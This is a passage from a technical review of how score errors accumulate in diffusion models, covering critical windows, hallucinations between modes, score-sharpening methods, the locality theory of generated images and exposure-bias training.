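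If the data satisfy the inequality, the factor √T in the score term becomes √(1 + log(1 + C)), apart from a smaller term, ε²T. For the bell curve with T = 18.4 and C = 1, the factor falls from about 4.3 to 1.3, leaving out the constants in front. With the constants from the formal proofs, it falls only from about 3.0 to 2.0. The larger benefit is that the main term no longer grows with T.

The proof tracks the expected final value of a quantity f between 0 and 1, such as a grader's rating, given the current noisy sample at each noise level. An error in the score affects this expectation in proportion to its slope. As noise is added, the variance of the expected value falls at a rate of twice the mean squared slope. Since the variance of f is at most 1/4, this limits the total mean squared slope over all noise levels. If the slopes were spread evenly over the whole time T, the effect of the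 errors would add up to order √T. But the Poincaré inequality makes the variance decay exponentially, so nearly all the sensitivity falls within a final stretch of length about ½ log C, plus a constant. Errors made earlier, when the sample is still mostly noise, hardly affect the result.

The result ignores discretization, and it requires a small score error at every noise level, whereas many analyses assume only that the average error over noise levels is small. It also becomes weak when modes are separated. For two neighbouring clusters in Aithal and colleagues' training data, C is around e^42, so the new factor is about 6.6, worse than the 4.3 of the ordinary bound.

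### Why mode proportions go wrong

For data with several modes, Giapitzakis and colleagues prove a bound for one quantity f at a time. If the Poincaré inequality holds within each mode with constant K, then K replaces C for any f that has the same average in every mode. If cat and dog photographs are equally sharp on average, sharpness is such a quantity, but the share of cats is not, because it is 1 in one mode and 0 in the other. A model can therefore draw convincing cats and dogs but too many cats.

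The modes' shares are so fragile because the score barely depends on them at low noise. Close to one mode and far from the others, the density is that mode's own density times its share, and multiplying a density by a constant doesn't change the gradient of its logarithm. A mixture of 50% cats and 50% dogs therefore has practically the same score at every photograph as a mixture of 90% and 10%. The score depends on the shares only at noise levels where the modes overlap. *On the Robustness of Langevin Dynamics to Score Function Error* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts diffusion models with Langevin dynamics, an older method that uses only the score of the clean data. The error of diffusion models grows in proportion to the average score error, but the paper shows that Langevin dynamics has no such guarantee.

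Giapitzakis and colleagues connect their bound to studies in which diffusion models distorted the shares of image categories. They acknowledge that this evidence is inconclusive, because a study of text-to-image models traced much of the apparent distortion to prompts that differed from those in the training data.

### Critical windows

Several groups have noticed that a diffusion model determines a feature of an image, such as its class or background colour, within a short part of the chain. To analyse these parts, Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, use a thought experiment in which they add noise to a data point for a time t, run an exact generator back to time 0, and check whether the result lies in the same mode as the original point. It does for small t, but for large t the mode of the result no longer depends on the starting point.

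The table shows this calculation for two equally common clusters, each a bell curve with standard deviation 1, whose centres are each 10 from the midpoint between them.

| Diffusion time t | Distance of each noised centre from the midpoint | Samples that return to their own cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.1 | 50.5% |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 78% |
| 1.6 | 2 | 97% |
| 1.2 | 3 | 99.8% |

A generator that starts at T = 18.4 favours neither cluster for about the first three quarters of its diffusion time, then settles on one between about t = 4.6 and t = 1.2. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) proves that for such a pair of clusters, this window lies around the logarithm of the centres' distance from the midpoint (here log 10 = 2.3), and that its width does not depend on the number of dimensions. Placing the clusters a hundred times further apart would move the window only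 to about t = 6.9.

The effect of an error in the score depends on when it occurs. Later steps erase most of an error made before the window. An error made inside the window changes the share of samples in each cluster. An error made after it can distort a sample but hardly ever moves it to the other cluster. If the learned score has a constant error of 0.05 towards one cluster, the shares change, to first order, from 50:50 to about 55:45. Each cluster moves by only a tenth of its standard deviation, so inspecting single outputs would not reveal the error.

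With two clusters, the change in their shares stays close to ε however far apart they are. The error builds up when data have structure at many scales. Li and Chen prove that for clusters within clusters, the generator makes a sequence of choices, each in its own time window. For example, it might choose first between animals and vehicles, then between cats and dogs, then between breeds. If each of ten such 50/50 choices is off by ε, the total variation distance from the true distribution is about 2.5ε, compared with 0.8ε for a single shift of 2ε in a bell curve. The distance grows with the square root of the number of choices because a fixed score error can add error in every window.

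Giapitzakis and colleagues use the same idea to prove that their dependence on C is the best possible. They take two Gaussian distributions in many dimensions, with variances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in successive directions, and put their centres slightly to either side of zero. A single learned score has an error of at most ε for both distributions at every noise level, because each direction contributes to the error mainly at its own noise level. Yet the two distributions differ by an amount of order ε√(log C), as long as there are enough dimensions. For C = 1,024 there are 11 such directions, and the distance is about 1.3ε for small ε. Any sampler that relies only on this score produces the same output whichever distribution is the target, so for at least one of them its error is at least half that distance. For this pair, errors accumulate roughly as √T if T is no longer than it needs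 to be, but they stop growing if T is larger.

The windows also occur in language models. Instead of adding noise, Li and colleagues cut off the last tokens of a text and let the model write them again. They also study a simple model of problem solving in which a strong and a weak solver take random steps towards or away from the answer. In this model, the window has the same length however long the text is. In experiments with three language models on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, windows often coincided with the mistakes that led to a wrong answer. Li and colleagues argue that training on examples of corrections makes it easier for a model to recover from such mistakes.

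*Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) gives a test for finding critical windows in diffusion models of text using only approximate scores. The test measures how well a random string agrees with the model's denoised version of it, compared with the agreement expected if all strings were equally likely. At high noise there is no difference. As the noise falls, the model's agreement becomes worse than this baseline, and the change marks the window.

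### An exact calculation for bell-curve data

An upper bound on the error does not give its actual size. Hurault, Terris and colleagues (2025), in *From Score Matching to Diffusion*, calculated the error for data that follow a bell curve in several dimensions, where the true score is linear and a linear model can learn it. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Their formulas hold when the step size, learning rate and score errors are small and the training set is large.

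In their result, score errors from all noise levels accumulate in the squared distance as an integral over the chain, with weights that depend on the noise level and on how much the data vary in each direction. This part of the squared distance is also proportional to the step size, so smaller steps reduce it. That is because the result assumes the score errors at different times are independent, so they partly cancel when there are many of them. In the one-dimensional example above, the error always pointed the same way, so no number of steps would have removed it. A real network uses the same parameters at all noise levels, so its errors at neighbouring levels are probably similar, which makes cancellation less effective.

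The calculation also shows that a generator should stop slightly before time 0. Stopping early leaves some noise in the output. This error vanishes quickly as the stopping time approaches 0, but the error from training the score grows without limit, in proportion to the integral of one over the noise variance. Hurault and colleagues checked this in ten dimensions with 100 training examples and a million generated samples. The error first fell with the square of the remaining time, then rose slowly, as the theory predicted, when they used ever smaller steps near the end. The rise did not appear with steps of equal size because the generator never came close enough to time 0.

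### Random and deterministic samplers

A sampler can also run without adding noise. At each step it moves x by h · (x + s(x)), which gives the score half the weight it has in the noisy sampler, and the only randomness is in the starting point. Both samplers produce the same distribution at every noise level if the score is exact and the steps are small, but their distributions differ when the score is learned.

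In the one-dimensional example, the true score cancels x, so a deterministic sampler with the exact score leaves every point where it started. An error of ε in the score shifts all points by ε per unit of diffusion time, and the sampler does not correct the shift. After T = 18.4, the outputs have shifted by 18.4ε, compared with 2ε for the random sampler. For ε = 0.01, the total variation distances are about 0.07 and 0.008, respectively. The amplification factor is 1 for the deterministic sampler and below 1 for the random sampler, but the random sampler adds new score error at twice the rate. The deterministic sampler therefore has the smaller shift over periods shorter than about 1.6 units of diffusion time.

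*Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) explains how adding noise can remove a sampler's earlier errors. The argument compares two samples at the same noise level, one from the generator's flawed distribution and one from the true distribution. If both receive Gaussian noise, the random draws can be paired so that the samples land on the same point with a probability equal to the overlap of the two bell curves. Samples that meet this way then follow the same rule with the same noise, so they stay together and the earlier error is gone. For two numbers that are 1 apart, noise with a standard deviation of 1 merges them with a probability of 62%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability is less than one in a million.

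An ordinary random sampler adds noise in many small steps, and between steps the learned score can drive the two samples apart again. Restart therefore separates adding noise from following the score. It runs the deterministic sampler down to a low noise level, then repeatedly adds enough noise in one step to return to a higher level and runs the sampler down again. In the bounds of Xu and colleagues, each repetition shrinks the error inherited from the start of the interval by a constant factor, while a deterministic sampler keeps all of it.

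Random samplers add more new error per step than deterministic ones. With steps of size δ, a simple deterministic method makes an error of order δ² per step, and its random counterpart makes one of order δ^1.5. At δ = 0.01, these are about 0.0001 and 0.001. This fits a pattern Xu and colleagues describe for image models, in which deterministic samplers produce better images with few steps but soon stop improving, and random ones overtake them with many steps. *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models* (2025) lists further reasons to prefer deterministic samplers, including that the same starting noise always gives the same image. The Restart sampler matched the image quality of the best earlier random sampler with a tenth of the steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and with half the steps on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures.

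Other work supports the basic claim. *Low-Dimensional Adaptation of Rectified Flow* (2026) finds that, on a mixture of two bell curves, samplers that add noise produce fewer endpoints in the sparse region than deterministic samplers do. For deterministic samplers, *Fast Convergence for High-Order ODE Solvers in Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2025) reviews earlier error bounds, some of which grow exponentially with T or with how sharply the learned score changes. These are upper limits, and in the one-dimensional example the growth is only linear.

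However, more noise is not always better. *The Effect of Stochasticity in Score-Based Diffusion Sampling* (2025) tracks the KL divergence along the chain and finds that noise corrects the distribution when the score is exact and only the starting point is wrong. When the score is also wrong, noise still corrects error carried over from earlier steps but amplifies the score error. Restart has the same trade-off, because each repetition uses the same imperfect scores and adds their error again.

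The noise level at which a sampler adds noise also limits which errors it can correct. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues reported a Restart interval between noise levels of 0.05 and 0.3, near the end of the chain. If the modes are too far apart for this noise to move a sample between them, the sample returns to the mode it came from, as in the last rows of the table. Restart can then improve the sample within its mode, but it can't correct the proportions between modes. Correcting those would require enough noise to take the sample back to the critical window. For harder tasks, Xu and colleagues use several intervals to reduce errors from earlier in the chain.

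## Experiments on known distributions: errors between modes

The bounds for diffusion models start from a given score error and limit its effect on the output. Experiments on known distributions show where that error arises. In the simplest cases, it is largest between modes.

### Why the gap is hard to learn

Suppose the data are single numbers from two equally common bell curves, centred on −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation σ of 0.05. The true score at x is

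(−x + 0.5 · tanh(0.5x/σ²)) / σ²

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Near each cluster this is a straight line that falls through zero at the centre, so it pulls samples inwards. At the midpoint it jumps, from −193 at x = −0.015 to +193 at x = 0.015, and about three quarters of the change happens within 0.005 of zero. The density at the midpoint is about 4·10⁻²² of the density at the peaks.

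Almost no data fall in the jump, so if a network's score were wrong by 200 across all of it, the average squared error would rise by less than 10⁻¹⁷. For comparison, the average squared score on the data is 400. Minimizing the loss therefore does practically nothing to make the network fit the jump, and the shape it learns there depends on its architecture and on how training proceeds.

The table shows how quickly added noise fills the gap and softens the jump for the same two clusters. (It leaves out the slight shrinking that most noising processes also apply.)

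| Standard deviation of the noise | Strongest pull away from the midpoint | Half-width of the jump | Density at the midpoint, relative to the peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 193 | 0.005 | 4·10⁻²² |
| 0.05 | 94 | 0.01 | 3·10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.1 | 35 | 0.025 | 0.00009 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.085 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | none | none | a single peak |

At a noise level of 0.2, many training points fall near the midpoint and the score changes gradually, so a network can learn it. The score becomes difficult to learn at lower noise levels, which a sampler reaches only in its last steps.

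### Mode interpolation

Aithal and colleagues trained their three-cluster model on 50,000 numbers and drew 100 million samples from it. They call the failure behind the stray samples *mode interpolation*, in which the model generates a point on the line between two plausible points, where the data have practically no probability. The learned score was noticeably smoother than the true one only in the last 20 or so steps of sampling. In their schedule, the noise at that stage has a standard deviation of at most about 0.24, which is roughly the level at which the table shows the gap emptying.

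Samples in the gaps became rarer as the training set grew and as the model used more steps. They were also rarer between clusters that were farther apart. When the third cluster moved from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2.

In two dimensions, the model was trained on 100,000 points from 25 clusters in a square grid, and its stray samples formed lines between neighbouring clusters. When the grid was rotated to stand on one corner, the stray samples still joined nearest neighbours, and none appeared along the horizontal axis, where the clusters were now further apart. Where the stray samples appeared therefore depended on the distance between clusters, not on the direction of the input axes.

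The most informative test replaced the network with the true score and kept the rest of the sampling process the same. No samples fell between the modes. The starting noise and step size were unchanged, so they are not enough to cause these errors without an error in the score. The link with step count suggests that taking more steps can reduce the errors caused by a smooth score, but the sampler with the true score did not need the extra steps.

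The image experiments support the same idea less directly. In one, the training data were 5,000 black-and-white pictures with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared with probability 0.5 and never more than once. About 5% of the generated pictures repeated a shape, for example with one square at the top and another at the bottom. Averaging two valid pictures pixel by pixel would give two grey squares, not two solid ones, so Aithal and colleagues looked for interpolation in the network's internal representation. They projected it onto a plane with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data, and found the two-square pictures between those with a square at the top and those with one at the bottom. This evidence is suggestive at best, because t-SNE does not preserve distances.

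They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. It generated sharp pictures, but some hands had missing fingers and others had six to eight. Such errors are usually blamed on training photographs in which objects hide some of the fingers. That explanation is less likely here because the hands were in full view. The experiment does not show that interpolation is the cause, however, since nobody knows the true score for photographs of hands.

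### How a smooth score strands a sample

An exact calculation shows how a small training error can leave many samples in a gap between modes. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, considered a training set of two numbers, −1 and 1. At a noise level with standard deviation s, the exact score for this set jumps at 0. Chen replaced the jump with a straight line across the middle and left the score unchanged within a distance κ·s of each point, where κ is a constant.

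A deterministic sampler with this score sends every point x in the middle stretch to x/(1 − κs). With κ = 2 and s = 0.2, the points between −0.6 and 0.6 spread over the interval from −1 to 1, and a point at 0.3 ends at 0.5. The smoothed score pushes these points outwards, but too weakly for them to reach a training point before the noise level falls to zero.

For small s, about 2.3% of samples start in the middle stretch and end in the gap. Yet the training loss of the smoothed score is only about 0.006, compared with 1 for a network that always predicts zero. Chen also proved that no function with the same loss can be much smoother. Smoothness here refers to the total amount the function bends, which weight regularization (a penalty on large parameters) limits in a small two-layer network. Networks that Chen trained with this penalty learned almost exactly this shape.

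### Evidence that smoothing is the cause

If smoothing causes interpolation, making the score smoother should produce more stray samples. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested this on three clusters at 1, 1.5 and 2. They made the learned score smoother by penalizing large weights more heavily and by training on fewer examples, and both changes put more samples between the modes. Both changes also make a network less accurate in general, so these tests do not fully isolate the effect of smoothness. However, the results agree with the true-score control, which makes the explanation credible.

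The paper gives the clusters' standard deviation as 0.035 in some places and 0.35 in another, but only 0.035 can be right. Two equal bell curves whose centres are 0.5 apart merge into one hump once their standard deviation reaches 0.25, so 0.35 would leave no gap to study. The paper counts a sample as a hallucination if it is more than six standard deviations from every centre, which makes each gap 0.08 wide when the standard deviation is 0.035. About 52 in a million samples from the ordinary model land in these gaps.

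Scarce data had a much larger effect on images. With the full set of shape pictures, 29.5% of the ordinary model's outputs broke the rules, rising to 57% with half the set and 90% with a quarter.

Bhosale and colleagues also offer a theorem. For a point at distance δ from the data, they prove that the model's density is at least

C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

Here C is the lowest density the model assigns anywhere on the data's support, S is the largest magnitude of the score, and L is the score's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest rate at which it changes from point to point. With S = 10, L = 100 and δ = 0.2, the density in the gap can't fall below 1.8% of C. A model whose score is small and smooth must therefore assign some probability to the region between the modes.

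The theorem does not support the paper's further conclusion that a steeper score suppresses such samples. Raising L reduces the lower bound on the density, but the density itself need not fall. For the true score of the two clusters at ±0.5, S is 193 and L is about 40,000, and the bound at the midpoint is around 10⁻³⁶¹ times C. The real density there is about 10⁻¹⁴ times the density at the edge of the nearest cluster, so the bound gives almost no information about it. The theorem also defines the score as the gradient of the log-density of the finished samples, which a trained network's output only approximates.

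For photographs of hands, Bhosale and colleagues compared the number of hallucinations with the score error and found R² = 0.44, so a straight-line fit on the error accounts for 44% of the variation in the number of hallucinations. This is moderate support. They had to estimate the true score by adding noise to the images, and they measured the score's error, not its smoothness.

### Sharpening the score

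Bhosale and colleagues' remedy is a term in the training loss that penalizes the network when its score changes too slowly from point to point. Computing the rate of change directly would take too much computation for images, so they infer it from the variance that the network predicts for each denoising step. The term has more weight at low noise, where the true score changes fastest.

They put the reduction in hallucinations at up to about 25%, which fits their tables best if it means percentage points. These are some of the results:

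| Data and model | Hallucinations before | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters on a line | 0.0052% | 0.0027% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 1.18% | 1.08% |
| Shapes, pixel model | 29.5% | 3.0% |
| Hands, pixel model | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| Hands, latent model | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Chessboards, pixel model | 71.0% | 56.0% |

A latent model removes noise from a compressed version of the image. The gain is small on the grid, where the true score is known, and large on the shapes, where it is unknown, so steeper scores at the gaps may not fully explain the improvement. Hallucination rates also vary between comparisons, and a second test on hands started at 11% and ended at 5%. Increasing the weight of the added term helped until it outweighed the ordinary loss and hallucinations rose again.

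A second method works on an already trained model. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, subtract a small multiple of the score's second derivative at each sampling step. Near a cluster the score is a straight line, so its second derivative is zero and the subtraction has no effect. The score bends on either side of a smoothed jump, and the subtraction raises it on one side and lowers it on the other, which makes the jump steeper. For images, exact second derivatives would take too much computation, so they estimate them by making small changes to the image in random directions.

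Out of 100,000 samples, the number between modes fell from 250 to 28 on a line and from 1,627 to 365 on a plane. In the pictures of shapes, the share with a repeated shape fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but the share that were blank rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. The method moved samples from one sparse region to another, so the share of good pictures barely changed, from 92.1% to 92.0%.

The right time to sharpen also differed. For single numbers, the true score has steep jumps only in the last 50 of 1,000 steps. For the shapes, sharpening worked between steps 600 and 800, when noise still made up roughly 10% to 35% of the variance. Pictures with and without a square differ in many pixels, so they lie far apart and the sampler settles on one kind earlier, as the theory of critical windows predicts. Errors between modes arise late in sampling only when the modes are close together.

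*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) describes another method that acts during sampling. It sharpens the score selectively by steering each step towards a class chosen for the current sample. When Bhosale and colleagues compared methods on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, this one had the highest precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones), at 0.75. Its recall (the share of real images that resemble some generated one) was only 0.23. Their own method, used with a latent model, reached a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.51, compared with 0.56 and 0.41 for the latent model alone.

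### Generators that start from one connected cloud of noise

Changing the training loss can't remove every error between modes. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns random noise into an image in a single pass, and trains against a second network that learns to tell its images from real ones. The noise usually comes from one bell curve, which forms a connected cloud. A continuous function can stretch this cloud but can't tear it. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) therefore argues that a GAN that covers several separate types of image must also generate something between them.

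Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) showed in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* that, to produce two equal bell curves with standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart, the function must have a Lipschitz constant (maximum steepness) of at least σ · exp(D²/(8σ²)). For the clusters at ±0.5 with σ = 0.05, that is 2.6·10²⁰. Developers often limit a network's steepness to stabilize training. If the limit is 10 and the samples divide equally between the clusters, at least 1.6% must fall in the empty stretch between −0.2 and 0.2.

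Doubling the width of the empty stretch would double this share, since more of the generator's noise would map to the gap. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) proved more generally, in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, that the best possible precision of a GAN falls as the modes move apart or become more numerous. They also improved several GANs by discarding samples from places where the generator stretches its input most. Aithal and colleagues found that diffusion models produce fewer samples between modes as the modes move apart, so the two kinds of generator leave samples there for different reasons.

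Normalizing flows, which turn noise into data through invertible steps, have the same difficulty. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) notes that a flow must put some probability in the empty space between modes if its noise has fewer modes than the data. In *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (2021), an eight-layer flow trained on a target with several modes left a thin filament of density joining them. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) proves that the flow or its inverse must stretch space without limit as the flow's output approaches such a target.

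A diffusion model with a deterministic sampler also maps one connected cloud of noise to the data, yet Salmona and colleagues found that diffusion models fitted separate modes well while the score network stayed fairly smooth. This is possible because the stretching at each step multiplies along the chain. Over 1,000 steps, an average stretch of 4.8% per step near the midpoint is enough to reach a total of 2.6·10²⁰. Separating modes therefore requires an amplification factor above 1 at the boundary, even with the exact score. Two noisy samples on either side of the midpoint must end in different clusters, which is harmless because both clusters are valid. A smoothed score stretches too little and leaves some samples on the boundary.

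*Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) nevertheless argues that deterministic diffusion models and flows always leave bridges between separate modes, which in physics could represent forbidden states, such as a particle inside a barrier it can't enter. It recommends mixture density networks, which output the centres and widths of several bell curves directly instead of continuously transforming one connected distribution into separate modes. But a bridge can exist without holding enough probability to matter. The bridge between the two bell curves at ±0.5 has a relative density of 4·10⁻²², so low that no one would ever see a sample from it. How much probability a real model leaves there depends on how accurately it learned the steep part of the score.

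### When smoothing is useful

A model that reached the minimum of its training loss would be useless for most purposes. It would learn the score of the noised training set, and a sampler that follows that score exactly always ends at a training example. Aithal and colleagues' control instead used the score of the distribution that the training set came from. That score is known only when researchers define the distribution themselves, so the same control isn't possible for photographs.

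Chen therefore treats interpolation as a simple form of creativity. When the training points lie on a line in a high-dimensional space, smoothing the score doesn't weaken its pull toward the line, because the score has no jump to smooth in that direction. Along the line, the smoothed score spreads samples between the points. If the true data fill the line, these samples are correct and new. Chen also trained networks, without weight regularization, on points around a circle. They generated samples along the straight edges between neighbouring points, forming a polygon that came closer to the circle as the number of points grew. If the true data formed two separate clusters, samples between them would be errors. The only evidence in the training set of whether a gap is real or due to chance is the number of examples around it.

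*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* makes a similar point about images, citing work in which researchers deliberately steered a diffusion model to blend attributes that never occurred together in its training data. Chandran and colleagues likewise advise against using their own method to design new proteins, because the uncertain regions may contain the useful discoveries. Sharpening need not destroy novelty, though. Bhosale and colleagues generated 190,000 chessboards with each method and counted those that were legal and absent from the training set. The ordinary model produced 60,842, and the model with the added loss term produced 77,421. More than half of this gain came from learning the variance of each step, an older technique that their method requires.

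Besides smoothness, two limitations make convolutional networks creative: locality, meaning that they compute each pixel of the score from a small surrounding patch, and translation equivariance, meaning that they apply the same rule everywhere in the image. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives the best score that a network can have under these two restrictions. At each pixel, this score compares the noisy patch with all patches in the training set and pulls the pixel towards the centres of the ones that match best. Distant parts of the image can therefore settle on patches from different training images.

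The smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The exact score reproduces only those two. With patches of three by three pixels, any pattern is a possible output if each pixel matches the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule, but single-pixel stripes do not.

Kamb and Ganguli compared the output of their formula, which needs no training beyond measuring the patch size at each noise level, with that of trained networks that started from the same noise. On sets of digits, clothing, small photographs and faces, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 would mean identical images. This is unusually strong evidence for a theory of neural networks, because the formula predicts individual outputs rather than averages. Attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, weaken the match. For a network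 with attention, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only copies training images.

The formula also reproduced trousers with three legs and shirts with three sleeves. Late in sampling, the patches were less than about five pixels wide, so each region became a leg or a gap without information on how many legs the image already had. Mosaics of patches account for both the new images and the impossible ones. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to diffusion models whose pixels or tokens take a fixed number of values. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels but only 512 possible patches of three by three, so a modest training set can contain every patch. The explanation is weaker when patches are large or each position has many possible values, because the training set then contains few matches.

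### Garbled text and other broken rules

Image generators often produce signs with well-formed letters that spell nothing. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also attribute this to locality, though they found it in networks whose architecture does not impose it. They trained models on images of 8 or 16 parentheses in which the number of left parentheses was always even. The models soon drew clear symbols, but about half of the images broke the rule, the rate expected from random guessing. The error rate never improved with 16 symbols. With 8, the model eventually memorized much of its small training set but still broke the rule in 25% of images.

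Interpolation between modes in pixel space cannot explain these errors. If a left parenthesis counts as 1 and a right one as −1, every sequence is a corner of a high-dimensional cube. A corner never lies on a line between two other corners, so an image of clear symbols in a forbidden order does not lie between valid images. The model has combined plausible symbols without following the rule for their order.

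Lu and colleagues explain why training overlooks such a rule. For example, if the product of three symbols must be 1, the valid sequences are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Any two positions show all four combinations equally often, so one symbol gives no information about another. The network must combine all three to detect the rule. They prove that if each output of a two-layer network depends only on its own position, gradient descent preserves this property. They also prove that training from small initial weights first drives the network close to this state. A larger network can leave this state later, so the theorem explains only a delay in learning the rule.

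The local dependency ratio measures this effect. It is the share of the network's sensitivity to the input, when producing one symbol, that comes from that symbol's own region, so it is 1 if the rest of the image has no influence. Another test used four handwritten digits in a square, where the upper two had to have the same sum as the lower two. In a convolutional network with some attention layers, the ratio stayed above 0.75 and only 20.6% of the images were correct, compared with 6.7% for random digits. In a transformer, the ratio fell after 30,000 to 50,000 training steps, and accuracy rose at the same time to about 90%.

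The transformer had not learned addition. Lu and colleagues had withheld 200 of the 670 valid combinations from training, and fewer than 0.5% of the generated images showed one of them. Choosing digits independently at random would produce one 2% of the time. The model had moved from combining digits at random to repeating the combinations it had seen.

This account may also explain why studies disagree about the number of sampling steps. Aithal and colleagues found that more steps reduced hallucinations, but Bhosale and colleagues saw no clear effect on chessboards, where 62% to 70% of the ordinary model's images were invalid at every setting from 50 to 250 steps. A board with two white kings breaks a rule about the whole image, and taking smaller steps with the same score gives the network no new information about distant squares.

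Real text is less extreme than these constructed examples, because neighbouring letters are correlated. When Lu and colleagues trained models on 1,000 common English words and 1,000 Chinese characters, they still saw nonsensical combinations early in training, followed by memorization. They also estimated a high local dependency ratio when two large image generators, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, drew text. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish that locality causes the garbled text in such models, because no one tested whether changing the ratio improves the spelling.

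## Experiments that train image and video models on their own outputs

A network that has learned the wrong score can produce an impossible image even when every input it receives is correct. Exposure bias is a separate cause of error. Researchers can test for it by training a model on its own errors, or on an imitation of them, and checking whether its rollouts improve. The test needs good controls because this training often changes other things too, such as the smoothness of the network.

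### Imitating errors in image models

Ning, Sangineto and colleagues (2023), in *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, imitated a sampler's errors with random noise. They added a second, smaller amount of noise to each training input but kept the original noise as the target, so the network was trained to predict correctly from slightly wrong inputs.

They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in generated and real images. A lower FID is better. In one test, they added noise to real 32-by-32-pixel ImageNet images up to a chosen step, then let the model remove it.

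| Denoising steps | 100 | 300 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID, ordinary training | 0.98 | 1.81 | 2.59 | 3.11 | 3.54 |
| FID, extra noise in training | 0.97 | 1.59 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 2.74 |

The rise along each row is weak evidence that errors accumulate, because a model that starts from a lightly noised photograph only has to restore fine detail, while one that starts from pure noise must generate the whole picture. The difference between the rows is stronger evidence. It grows from 0.01 after 100 steps to 0.80 after 1,000, as one would expect if the extra noise mainly prevents errors that the sampler builds up by itself.

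Noisier inputs alone do not explain the improvement. In a control experiment, Ning and colleagues gave the network the same noisy inputs but made all of the noise the target, and the results were worse than with ordinary training. If the second dose of noise has γ times the strength of the first, the ideal prediction in their method is the control's ideal prediction divided by √(1 + γ²), which is 0.5% smaller when γ = 0.1. Predicting slightly less noise is correct if the sampler's intermediate images vary a little more than true noised images do, and accumulated random errors would make them vary more.

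Ning and colleagues attribute the gain to smoothness, since a smooth network reacts less to a small error in its input. Penalizing steepness directly also improved the images, though by less. In the experiments on separate modes, however, a smoother score left more samples in the gaps between them. Both results are possible because smoothing can lower the amplification factor but raise the per-step error where the true score is steep. FID averages over the whole distribution, so it can improve even if a few more impossible images appear.

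Li and van der Schaar object that random noise cannot imitate the complicated errors of a real sampler, so they train on errors that the model itself makes. They add noise to a real image, let the model denoise it for up to five steps, and measure the maximum mean discrepancy between a batch of the results and a batch of real images at the same noise level. This discrepancy is large when images in one batch resemble each other more than they resemble the other batch. They add it to the training loss, with more weight near the end of the chain.

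The term lowered FID from 3.61 to 2.93 on CIFAR-10, from 3.62 to 2.55 on small ImageNet images, and from 1.73 to 1.22 on the CelebA face dataset. When the short runs started from random noise instead of a noised real image, FID on CIFAR-10 was 3.38. Five steps from pure noise do not reach the states that a long run would, so the short runs need a realistic starting point.

These gains can't be attributed to reduced exposure bias alone, because the term penalizes any mismatch between generated and real images, whatever caused it. Li and van der Schaar's error curves are also hard to interpret. After training with the new term, the error stayed nearly flat along the chain instead of rising as it does in ordinary models. But this curve compares the generated images with the altered inputs used in training, which are no longer true noised images. It therefore shows that the model's inputs during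 generation resemble its training inputs, but not that its images stay close to true noised ones.

They also state that the KL divergence always lies between a quarter of the discrepancy and the full discrepancy. This is not true in general. For example, two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 10 apart have a KL divergence of 50, but the discrepancy cannot exceed 2 under one of the similarity measures they use.

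### Adding a known error at every step

Quantization stores each of a network's numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This saves memory but makes each prediction slightly wrong. Because the original network is still available, researchers can run both versions on the same input and measure the error a single step introduces. They can also start both from the same noise and measure how much the finished images differ.

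Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Error Propagation Mechanisms and Compensation Strategies for Quantized Diffusion Models*, describe the difference δ between the two runs with a recursion for a deterministic sampler:

δ(t−1) = A(t) · δ(t) + B(t) · ε(t)

Here ε(t) is the new error that the quantized network adds at step t, and B(t) is a weight that shrinks with the step size. The factor A(t) has two parts. One is √(α(t−1)/α(t)), where α is the share of an image's variance that comes from the original picture. The other is B(t) · J(t), where J(t) is the rate at which the predicted noise changes with the input.

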